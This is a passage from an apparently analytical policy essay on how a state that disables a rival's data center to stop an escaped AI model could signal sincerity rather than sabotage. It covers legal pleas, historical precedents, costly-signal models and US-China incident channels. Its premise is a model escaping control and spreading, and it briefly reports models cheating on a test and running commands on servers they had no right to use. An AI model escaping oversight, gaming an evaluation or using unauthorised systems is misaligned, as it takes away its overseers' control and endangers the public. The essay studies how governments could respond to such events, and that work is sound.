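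A state pleading necessity has to establish the danger objectively, and fearing that it might exist is not enough. But in a 1997 case over a Hungarian and Slovak dam project, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril can count as imminent once it is certain and inevitable. In principle this could cover a model that is still contained but sure to escape, though it's hard to see how A could show such certainty about a model inside B's building. The court also held that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. It rejected Hungary's plea partly because Hungary had other ways to deal with the dangers it feared, even if they cost more.

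A's choice of method also affects whether it can plead necessity. Necessity can't excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no state may set it aside, and lawyers usually count the ban on aggression as one. Poblador (1982) discusses whether necessity could ever justify ignoring treaty limits on force, which is still disputed. A brief cyber operation that B can reverse might violate B's sovereignty without counting as a use of force, which would leave A some room to plead necessity, while a missile strike would leave very little.

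### Pleading self-defense

If A uses force, its lawyers will probably cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, as Israel did in 1981 and the United States did in 2025. The article preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs," until the Security Council has acted. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council, and customary international law also requires its response to be necessary and proportionate.

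A would struggle with the first requirement. A model loose inside B's data center hasn't attacked A. If it broke into A's networks, the intrusion would probably fall well short of an armed attack, as most do, and B wouldn't have ordered it. The United States and some other governments claim a right to strike armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. A might try to extend that claim to an AI system, but many states reject it even for armed groups.

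Some governments also claim a right to act just before an attack. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American-owned vessel that British forces destroyed on American territory in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded proof of a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." The two governments agreed on the principle and settled the matter by letter in 1842. Taking down a rapidly spreading model might meet Webster's test, but not if A had been watching the model for three weeks.

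Self-defense also sounds much more hostile than necessity, because it implies that B has attacked A or is about to. So a sincere government that used a missile would have a legal reason to accuse B of something it doesn't believe B did. B might respond better if the government did what Britain did in 1967 and described the danger without making a legal argument.

Neither plea would change the legal result of a missile strike. Just Security explains that hostilities between two states begin an international armed conflict, whose rules apply equally to both sides regardless of who was in the right. On that reasoning, A's strike would put A and B in an armed conflict even if A had acted to save them both.

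### Could a saboteur plead the same?

A saboteur could also plead necessity. Germany did when it occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, and jurists have since treated the episode as a classic abuse of the plea. But the plea commits a state to claims about what happened, which others may be able to check later.

Arbitrators examined a claim of emergency in a dispute between France and New Zealand. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship belonging to the environmental group Greenpeace, in Auckland. France later agreed to keep two of its officers on Hao, a Pacific atoll, for three years. It took both home early and pleaded distress, which covers emergencies that threaten people's lives and is a narrower plea than necessity. The arbitrators asked whether the emergency was real and exceptional, whether France had tried in good faith to get New Zealand's consent, and whether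 it had restored the agreed arrangement once the emergency was over.

France made the same plea of emergency for removing both officers, and the arbitrators accepted it for only one. He had a real medical problem, which a New Zealand doctor who examined him afterward did not deny. France could therefore remove him, but it should have sent him back later. The other officer was pregnant and had a dying father, but the arbitrators found no emergency that justified removing her.

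The same questions would work quite well for A. Did it ask B first? Could B's own engineers examine the model and confirm the escape? Did A let the center restart once the danger had passed? A saboteur who invented the escape would fail the second, but one who exploited a real escape and wanted only a short delay might pass all three.

B can't wait for an answer like that. The arbitrators ruled in 1990, more than two years after France removed the first officer, and B would have only hours. Both governments had also agreed to arbitration, which rivals in a crisis might not do.

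### What the accepted cases had in common

| Case | Were the parties rivals? | Host consent | Could outsiders see the danger? | Did the actor admit it? | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Torrey Canyon* | No | None on record, but no protest | Yes | Yes | One wreck |
| Emotet | No, the target was a criminal group | From the eight governments that took part | Yes | Yes | One network |
| Osirak | Yes | No | Disputed, and inspectors had reported no breach | Yes | One site |
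| Stuxnet | Yes | No | Disputed | No | One plant, though the software spread |
| June 2025 strikes | Yes | No | Disputed, though inspectors had reported breaches | Yes | Three sites for the United States, far more for Israel |
| Gulf data centers | Yes, at war | No | No | Yes | Three sites at first, then a list of dozens |

Admitting an attack isn't enough to keep it from being read as hostile, since the attackers did so in three of the four hostile cases. Limiting its scope isn't enough either, as Israel found in 1981. Both probably help a little, because B can't consider A's explanation if A stays silent, and a wider attack would be more alarming.

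Consent explains much of the reaction to Emotet but not to the *Torrey Canyon*, since Britain seems to have acted without Liberia's formal agreement. In both accepted cases, the actor and the host weren't rivals and anyone could see the danger. All four hostile cases lacked both features, so the table can't show which one matters more. It's unclear whether Moscow would have kept quiet if the tanker had been Soviet. It might have suspected that Britain wanted to destroy or search the ship, although the oil on the beaches would still have made the danger obvious.

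Rivalry probably matters a lot because it sets B's starting point in the earlier calculation, where visible danger is the evidence. A and B are rivals, B hasn't consented, and almost nobody outside the data center can see what the model is doing. A's takedown would therefore resemble the hostile cases in every respect that A can't easily change.

But six cases are very few. Even if rivals accepted half of all such acts as emergencies, four hostile readings in a row would occur by chance about one time in sixteen. These are also famous cases that people remember because they illustrate a point, rather than a random sample. Adding Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor would make the pattern less clear. Israel said nothing for years, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and didn't retaliate. Israel's silence may have helped by sparing Syria's government a public humiliation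 that could have forced it to respond.

The hostile readings were also broadly correct. Israel may have been sincere about Osirak, but it was protecting itself from an enemy and didn't claim to be rescuing Iraq. Nobody in these cases mistook a rescue for an attack, so the cases don't show how often a rival would make that mistake. They also involve oil, criminals' servers, centrifuges and ordinary cloud computing, not an out-of-control AI system that might keep spreading while the two governments argued about who had started it.

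## Which signals could separate the two?

A can choose how to carry out the takedown, what to give up along with it and how to behave afterward, even though it can't stop being B's rival or make an escaped model as visible as an oil spill. Any of these choices could be a useful signal to B if a sincere state is more likely to make it than a saboteur is.

### Why words fail

A saboteur can say anything that a rescuer can. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) explains that people can't credibly reveal private information when others see that they have an incentive to bluff. A saboteur would plainly have that incentive after disabling B's largest data center.

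Cheap talk, game theorists' term for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker, still has some value. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that officials who emphasize the same goals through years of meetings give a rival some evidence of what they want. The meetings also create channels through which governments can arrange signals that do require a sacrifice. If A's president phones B's president an hour after the outage, B probably won't believe the explanation, but it can use the call to demand something that a saboteur would not want to give.

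A longer explanation won't help much either. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses "mental proof" for an observable act that certifies something hidden in a person's mind, such as an intention, and argues that AI can weaken these proofs by making the acts easier. A 300-page technical dossier on the escape might once have shown B that A's experts had spent weeks on a real investigation, but a language model could now write one in an afternoon about an escape that never happened.

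### The separation condition

Costs do better than words if a sincere state would pay them and a saboteur wouldn't. Let V be what a sincere state gains by ending the danger, R what a saboteur gains from the rival's delay, and k the cost of the signal. Suppose B would retaliate so heavily after an attack without the signal that neither kind of state would risk one. Each then compares attacking and paying with not attacking at all:

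sincere state's net gain = V − k

saboteur's net gain = R − k

A sincere state goes ahead if k is less than V, and a saboteur stays away if k is more than R. So the signal separates them only if

R < k < V

For example, if V is 100, R is 30 and k is 40, a sincere state gains 60 and a saboteur loses 10, so only the sincere state attacks and sends the signal. If R is 150 instead, k would have to exceed 150 to deter the saboteur, but a sincere state won't send the signal if k exceeds 100, so no value of k separates the two. At a k of 120, only the saboteur would send the signal, and B would do better to treat it as evidence of sabotage.

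R is the value of one delay, not of winning the whole AI race. If winning is worth 5,000 to A, and a ten-day delay for B raises A's chance of winning by 0.6 percentage points, R is 30. If the race is nearly over and the same delay raises A's chance by three points, R is 150. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner dominates the loser in every field and the loser has no credible way to strike back. Leaders who believed this would value winning enormously, and R could easily exceed V. But V may also grow late in the race, since a more capable model is more dangerous if it escapes.

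The condition assumes that A knows before it attacks that it will have to give something up. Suppose a saboteur attacks secretly and plans to give up 40 to pose as a rescuer only if B traces the attack. If it puts the chance of that at 50%, it expects to lose 20, which is less than the 30 it gains. Once B has traced the attack, any state that would lose more than 40 from retaliation would give up 40 to avoid it, whatever its motive. B should therefore give much more weight to a signal that A sends before B has identified the attacker.

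A government with both motives could also pass. If a minor escape gives it a V of 20 and R is 30, the attack is worth 50, so the government would give up 40 even though neither motive alone would be enough.

In all these examples, both kinds of state lose the same amount by sending the signal, but they don't have to. A signal that loses a sincere state 20 and a saboteur 160 would work even with R at 150. A sincere state wants the model stopped and has no reason to mind if the rest of B's work resumes the next day, whereas a saboteur has a strong reason to. So A should look for signals that give B back its lost time, or that stop A from using that time to get ahead.

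### A matching pause

A could stop its own AI research for as long as B's is down. This matching pause would be expensive, but it works mainly because it removes R, since a saboteur that pauses for as long as its victim gains no advantage over it.

If each of the ten days is worth 15 to a saboteur, R starts at 150, and a complete ten-day pause reduces it to zero. A pause that stops only eight days' work leaves R at 30, low enough for a loss of 40 to separate the two kinds of state again. A complete pause also deters the government that had both motives, since it would now lose 40 to end a danger it values at 20.

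A would have to stop the research that makes models more capable, but it could keep other systems running. It might need its best models to hunt for copies of B's, and its citizens could go on using existing services. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing for capability research and 19% for serving customers. If that company stopped serving customers and continued the research, the public would notice the pause, but B would gain nothing from it.

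A saboteur could announce a pause that barely slows its own AI program. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining (the first and usually the largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days if other research continued. Lifland (2026), who gives this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

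If A answered B's ten-day outage with a six-week delay like Anthropic's, the delay would look four times as generous as necessary, yet A could still end up about a week ahead. Anthropic's own delay may well be sincere.

Partial pauses achieve little, according to Gould and Bostock (2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, they model a rule that would make companies wait 60 days before using each new model for research. They estimate that superintelligence would arrive only about four months later, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For B to trust a pause, it would need to know what A's computers were doing, not just that A had postponed one training run.

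A matching pause also reassures B less if A is already ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If A leads by nine months and both sides stop for ten days, A still leads by nine months and can use its better models during the pause. If B had been closing the gap by one day in every three, it would lose about three days of catching up.

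The pause could even set B back further. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) favor slowing American AI partly because this would slow China too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. Over ten days the effect would be small, but a Chinese official who had read the argument might not see an American pause as a sacrifice.

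If A has no AI program, it has nothing to pause. It also has less to gain from B's delay, which should make B less suspicious, unless A is acting for an ally that has an AI program. In that case, the ally would have to pause, and it might not agree to.

Even a sincere government might refuse to pause. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace deliberately. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." A ten-day pause is much shorter, but other rivals would gain ten days on both A and B. Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China."

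### Reassurance from a leading state

Patell and Guest (February 2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries, before anyone has attacked, that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to do so easily. They call this restraint. If rivals don't believe in it, they may attack first.

The theory they use goes back to Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Quek added two more kinds of cost by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. The last column below applies all four to A.

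| Kind of cost | When A pays | Does it depend on A's later conduct? | Example after a takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, A pays only if it breaks its word | A publicly promises not to attack again |
| Sunk | At once | No | A gives up a secret source to show B its evidence |
| Installment | Later | No | A commits itself to paying for B's repairs over two years |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, A recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A deposits AI chips abroad and loses them if it exploits the outage |

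Patell and Guest find sunk and installment costs poorly suited to signaling restraint. Restrained and aggressive states both want to avoid a war, but an aggressive state also wants to dominate everyone afterward, so it has even more reason to accept these costs. Tying hands could fail because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that had become dominant might not care what others thought. They find reducible costs more promising because the state stands to lose something material, whether or not anyone is outraged.

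Quek's experiments give reducible costs some further support. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. Quek varied the cost of the threat and asked how likely the country was to carry it out. With sunk costs, tied hands and installments, only a high cost made the threat more credible than one with no cost. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The participants were ordinary people judging threats between imaginary countries, not ministers judging reassurances after an attack, but the result is a reason to avoid token gestures. In an earlier experiment by Quek, participants were equally likely to back down whether or not the other side had sunk a cost.

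### What carries over to a takedown

Patell and Guest's restrained state gains only peace by proving its restraint, while a sincere A also gains V, the end of the danger. A sunk cost could therefore separate a rescuer from a saboteur if V is larger than R, even though it can't separate a restrained power from an aggressive one.

A is at a disadvantage because it has already attacked. The leading state that Patell and Guest describe can still hope that its rivals are unsure whether it would ever harm them, but B knows that A was willing to disable B's largest data center.

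Patell and Guest describe two problems that powerful AI creates for any signal. The first is that power may shift, so a penalty that looks huge today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. This matters less for A, because its promise to leave B alone has to hold only until Friday. But if the race is nearly over, even ten days could shift the balance.

Intentions may also change, and this problem carries over almost entirely. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back only if

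p ≤ c ÷ L

where p is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, c is what fighting would cost the rival, and L is what the rival would lose if the state did turn on it. If fighting costs 20 and the loss would be 100, the rival attacks once it puts the chance of a change of heart above 20%. A's cabinet could be sincere on Monday and notice by Thursday how weak B has become. American assurances about the limited aims of the June 2025 strikes on Iran were followed eight months later by a much larger war.

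Narrow promises are probably better than broad ones because they are easier to check. Patell and Guest discuss weapons with built-in limits that would prevent their use in a first strike. Such a weapon would have to determine who started a war, which is hard to do and easy to manipulate. A limit based on location is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect where it is. Likewise, B could check a promise that A will touch nothing outside one data center before noon on Friday much more easily than a promise that A means no harm.

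Escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable, might help even when R is very large. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips somewhere it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. Suppose A had deposited chips worth 300 before the crisis and would lose them if a panel later judged its takedown to be sabotage. If the panel caught 60% of saboteurs and wrongly condemned 10% of sincere states, a saboteur would expect to lose 180 and a sincere state 30. With R at 150 and V at 100, only the sincere state would go ahead.

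Escrow works as a signal because what A loses depends on how it acts. It would need a panel that both sides trusted. Patell and Guest regard the idea as speculative and far outside normal policy. They warn that an aggressive state might take its assets back by force, although the host could destroy them first.

A only has to reassure B enough to prevent retaliation. Patell and Guest point out that reassurance succeeds if it keeps a rival below the point at which it would attack. An escrow can provide that reassurance without revealing A's motive, because it would restrain A even if A were a saboteur.

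### Comparing the signals

A could combine several signals. The estimates below are judgments about a typical case in which A has disabled one large data center.

| Signal | Cost to a sincere state | Cost to a saboteur | How soon B can check | How a saboteur could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming responsibility | Moderate, since it invites retaliation | Similar, or higher if it had hoped to stay hidden | Hours | Admit the act and lie about the reason |
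| Narrow scope | Low, unless copies have spread | Low if one center was all it wanted | Hours for visible damage, weeks for hidden intrusions | Attack one vital site now and others later |
| Reversibility | Low, though someone might restart the model | High, since B recovers its time | Days | Leave faults that slow the restart |
| Sharing evidence | High if it exposes a source | Low if the escape is real or the evidence forged | Hours for facts B can confirm itself, weeks for the rest | Forge evidence or exaggerate a minor escape |
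| Matching pause | High | High, plus most or all of R | Hours for idle buildings, weeks for hidden research | Pause only on paper |
| Outside inspection | Moderate, since inspectors may learn secrets | High if there was no escape | Days to weeks | Choose friendly inspectors or limit what they see |
| Help with restoration | Low to moderate | High if the help works | Days to weeks | Help slowly and spy along the way |
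| No later exploitation | Low | Whatever is left of R | Months to years | Wait until B stops watching |

Reversibility, help with restoration and a matching pause best separate the two kinds of state, because they take away what a saboteur wanted. Claiming responsibility and keeping the attack narrow are weak signals by themselves, as the Osirak raid showed, but A almost has to use them. B can't attribute a pause or an offer of help to the attacker if the attacker denies having attacked.

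Governments may have trouble with even this first step. American law defines covert action partly by the intent to hide the government's role, so a president who ordered a takedown as a covert action would be planning not to claim it. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight congressional leaders. Briefing the full committees might leave a dated record that the aim was to stop a model, and opposition members could confirm it. A government committing sabotage could fake such a record only by deceiving its own legislators or persuading many of them to go along with the lie.

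A's conduct at home could also be revealing. Quek recalls that during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received the report shortly before writing to propose a settlement. Preparing for casualties is expensive and helps only if a war is coming.

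A state that truly believed a dangerous model was loose would prepare for it. Before the takedown, it might search its own data centers for copies and disconnect some of its power companies and hospitals from the internet. If the danger is real, the protection these precautions provide offsets some of the disruption they cause. A saboteur that had invented the escape would have to disrupt its own economy just to look convincing. The precautions are weaker evidence when the escape is real, since a saboteur exploiting it would want to protect itself too.

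### Would evidence expose A's sources?

Intelligence agencies would object to sharing evidence because doing so could get an informant killed or lead B to shut off A's hidden access to its systems. A would then be unable to see what was happening the next time a model escaped.

A could reduce the problem by telling B where to look instead of how A knows. If A names a computer outside the data center that the model has taken over, B's engineers can examine it themselves. They have more reason to trust evidence they gathered themselves, though B could still suspect A of planting it. A tip can also reveal its source if only a few people knew the fact, so before the takedown, while there is still time to argue about it, A's agencies would have to prepare a version they could safely release.

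A might also show the most sensitive material privately to a third country that B trusts. This would protect the source better than publishing the material, but B would have to rely on that country's judgment. If A and B are bitter rivals, B may also trust few countries that have access to A's secrets.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable. After the outage, B will investigate how A reached its systems and knew what was inside, and it may discover the intrusion A used for the takedown. A has little reason to protect a source that B is about to find anyway. But A might be right to withhold evidence that would get a human source killed, even if that made B more suspicious.

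Giving up the source has some value as a signal because A loses it whatever B does next. If A loses 40 by giving it up, B learns that A was willing to lose 40. But B may not know what the source was worth, and A could give up one it was about to lose anyway. Dramatic evidence can also be wrong. In 1962 American diplomats showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of real Soviet missiles in Cuba, but the intelligence about Iraqi weapons that Secretary of State Colin Powell presented to the Council in 2003 turned out to be largely wrong.

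### What A's best attempt would look like

Suppose A prepares everything before it acts. Within minutes of the outage, before B has traced anything, A's president calls B's and admits the attack. A names the model, says where B's engineers can find signs of the model outside the center, and promises to attack nothing else before noon the next day. A has designed the attack so that B can restart its payment systems within hours and everything else except the model within ten days.

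A also stops its own capabilities research and says it won't resume until B's center is running again, so a saboteur that delayed the repairs would extend its own pause, and a sincere government would have a selfish reason to help with them. Finally, A offers to pay for the repairs and invites experts from countries acceptable to both sides to examine the model and check the pause.

With the earlier illustrative numbers, the delay is worth 150 to a saboteur. If A can secretly continue a fifth of its research, the pause cuts that value to 30. Suppose A also loses 25 in work and business from the pause and 15 from the rest of the package, for a total of 40. A sincere state that values ending the danger at 100 still has a net gain of 60, while a saboteur has a net loss of 10.

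If A could hide half its research, a saboteur would still gain 75 from the delay and be willing to give up 40 for it. B would have to estimate the hidden share itself, probably with very little evidence, and whether it believed A might depend on that estimate.

The package would be politically difficult too. A's president would have to tell voters that the country had attacked a rival, would pay for the damage and was holding back its own AI companies to be fair. Ministers would want to drop the pause first because it costs the most, but a saboteur could then send the remaining signals at a cost of only 15 and gain up to 150.

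### The best evidence comes too late

B's leaders may have to decide whether to retaliate on the first evening. By then they will know that A has admitted the attack and that nothing else seems to have failed. They may have found the model where A said it was, and satellites or power readings may suggest that some of A's data centers are idle. They won't know whether A is continuing its research elsewhere, whether B's center will restart, or what A will do in six months.

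If the first day's signals were twice as likely from a sincere state as from a saboteur, B's estimate in the earlier example would rise only from 10% to about 18%. The restart ten days later could raise it a good deal more, and A's conduct over the following year could raise it further, but B may already have retaliated.

Investigations take time even when nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI had its own records of the Hugging Face break-in and took five weeks after disclosing it to publish a full account. B's investigators would be working on damaged systems and getting help from the country that damaged them.

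Patell and Guest's model has the same order of events. The leading state sends its signal, the rival decides whether to attack, and then the leading state shows whether it will abuse its power. Good behavior at the last stage can therefore influence the rival's decision only if the rival has some reason to expect it beforehand.

A could partly solve this by breaking its promises into steps with deadlines. It might restore B's payment systems within six hours, let B's engineers speak to the people who planned the takedown within a day, and admit inspectors within three days. B could hold off until each deadline and reconsider if A missed one. B would get some of the evidence sooner and never have to wait more than two days before checking A's conduct again. This doesn't help if B fears that an invasion or a nuclear strike will come before the next deadline, or if a saboteur is willing to meet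 the early deadlines to gain time for a second attack.

Automatic penalties could also help, because B wouldn't have to win an argument with A before they applied. Patell and Guest give the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent. If any party reported a serious breach to the Security Council, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule could make A forfeit its deposited chips if B's center wasn't running by the tenth day, unless a panel excused the delay. But a penalty this rigid would give B a reason to delay its own repairs, and it might punish a sincere A for finding more copies of the model.

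Almost all of this would have to be set up before the takedown. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites policy researcher Chris Meserole's warning that an accident with military AI would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate if another country took it for aggression. The paper concludes that states need ways to communicate about such failures before they deploy autonomous weapons. A takedown would need at least as much preparation. For example, B's engineers can't recognize an idle data center in A from its power readings unless they already know what normal readings look like.

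## What could states agree on beforehand?

If A and B wait until after the outage to define an emergency, A will want a definition that covers what it did, and B will want one that doesn't. A year earlier, neither government knows whose model will escape. Either might need to stop a foreign model or might lose its largest data center to a takedown, so both have some reason to want a rule that is neither too loose nor too strict.

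Agreeing on rules beforehand works less well if a state can guess whether it will carry out a takedown or be the target of one. If everyone knows that state B's labs are careless, B will expect to be the target and will hold out for a strict definition of an emergency. A state that is well ahead in AI also has more to lose from any rule that permits takedowns. Even so, the two governments would probably make more progress in a year of routine negotiations than in a single evening during a crisis.

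An agreed procedure would also give B better evidence of A's motive. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere A would follow the procedure 80% of the time, while a saboteur would follow it only 10% of the time, because it could do so only when a real escape happened to give it the chance. If B initially puts the chance that A is sincere at 10%, it should raise that estimate to about 47% when A follows the procedure and lower it to about 2% when A ignores it.

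Prior agreement would also make A's legal defense easier. In general, a state that validly consents to an act can't complain that the act wronged it. If B had agreed that A could disable a particular center under stated conditions, and those conditions held, A wouldn't need to plead necessity. B could still argue that it had withdrawn its consent or that A had misjudged the conditions.

### What the text would have to settle

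The threshold for a permitted takedown is the hardest part of an agreement to write. An agreement could allow a takedown whenever a model was active on computers its operators had no right to use. OpenAI's models met that condition in July 2026, so a foreign state could have disabled one of the company's data centers because some models were cheating on an exam. The agreement could also require that the operators had failed to stop the model within twelve hours of learning of the activity. The July break-in would then probably not have qualified, because OpenAI began halting its test runs the day its alarm came.

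OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the models started running commands on Hugging Face's servers. A clock that starts only when the operator notices the problem gives more time to operators who monitor poorly, so it should also start when another government warns the operator. The agreement would also need a measure of severity, since a model can be out of control for a day without endangering anyone.

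The agreement would have to say what evidence A must show and how long B has to respond. A might have to name at least one computer, outside the center, where B's engineers could find the model themselves. Each government would also need to name the officials who can make these decisions, with deputies for nights and holidays.

States could agree on which sites A may disable, how long the outage may last, and which systems A must leave alone, such as payments and military communications. They should also agree on whether A must ask again before disabling a second data center if copies of the AI have spread.

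If A decides when the center can safely resume service, it can sabotage B by keeping the center closed indefinitely, but if B decides, it can switch the model back on the next morning. One compromise is to restart everything except the model on a fixed date unless outside experts object.

Precise terms can be abused. B's operators could announce at the last minute that they had stopped the model, and a saboteur could wait for a minor escape that just met the threshold. Vague terms are probably worse, since each state would interpret them in its own favor.

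The United States and China are far from agreeing on a text like this. Before their first AI talks under the Trump administration, the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model," according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

### A channel that reaches the right people

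The simplest arrangement is a crisis channel, through which A could tell B about the escape and ask B to deal with it. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, takes the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model. During the Cuban missile crisis a year earlier, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had to send urgent messages home by telegram, and he later recalled that the embassy could only pray that the messenger who collected them would not be delayed. Leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and several later crises.

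A fast message doesn't help if it goes to the wrong office. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar crews. They saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine and raised the alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the nuclear forces, for the first time. The Russians worked out within minutes that the rocket wasn't heading for them. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything, but the alarm reached the president even though Norway had given proper notice.

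A could make the same mistake. If it warns B's foreign ministry at night, the engineers at the data center and the officers at B's cyber command, who will see the outage first, may not know about the warning. The channel would have to reach them as well as B's president, and A and B would have to practice using it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

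B might also refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from the American defense secretary. An official who answers may be wrong in good faith, as OpenAI's leaders would have been on 15 July. Panda also warns that an AI could forge messages between governments, so both sides would need a way to confirm who was speaking.

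A saboteur could also use the channel, by sending a warning five minutes before the attack so it could later say it had given one. The agreement could require enough notice for B to act, perhaps six hours, but that would also give B time to block the takedown. If A was sincere, it might accept this requirement for a model that was spreading slowly, but with a fast-spreading model it would have to choose between following the rule and stopping the model.

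### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The seventh item in the Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version, which is nearly identical but refers to "SI incidents." SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The two governments should confirm that "SI incidents" include misbehavior by models that are far from superintelligent.

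In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Washington tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the meeting, the two leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

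The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) also cites Bessent as the source for the agreement. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

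| Subject | How did the governments announce it? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | In writing, by both in September | Topics more specific than "risks and benefits" |
| Channel for AI incidents | In writing, by both in September | A threshold for alerts, staff, and a procedure after an alert |
| Military crisis communication | In writing, as a plan to conclude a memorandum | The memorandum itself |
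| Exchange of testing methods | In Bessent's speech, as something he expected | A schedule and a list of tests |
| Guardrails | In Trump's remarks after Shenzhen | Any details |
| Human control of military AI | In Bessent's television interview | A definition of "major" military action and a way to check |

The gaps in the incident channel matter most for A and B. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It also said Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when its own models cause serious trouble. Such a channel would let B warn A about B's model, but in the example A has to warn B about B's model, and B doesn't believe the warning.

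Even if both governments signed it, the understanding on military AI would do little to help distinguish a takedown from sabotage, because people could order either one. It might still keep an automated system in B from retaliating before the two governments had spoken.

The channel may also not last. American and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. In an emergency, A's engineers could end up asking B's diplomats technical questions, such as whether a model had copied itself. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American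 administration, mainly because of how it was staffed. Also in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that understanding did not depend on staff to maintain it.

Chinese experts have their own reasons to want a working channel. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, warns that other countries could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

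### Monitoring and the problem of spying

A would need to rely less on B's word if it could check some of what B's computers were doing. Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they could also spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

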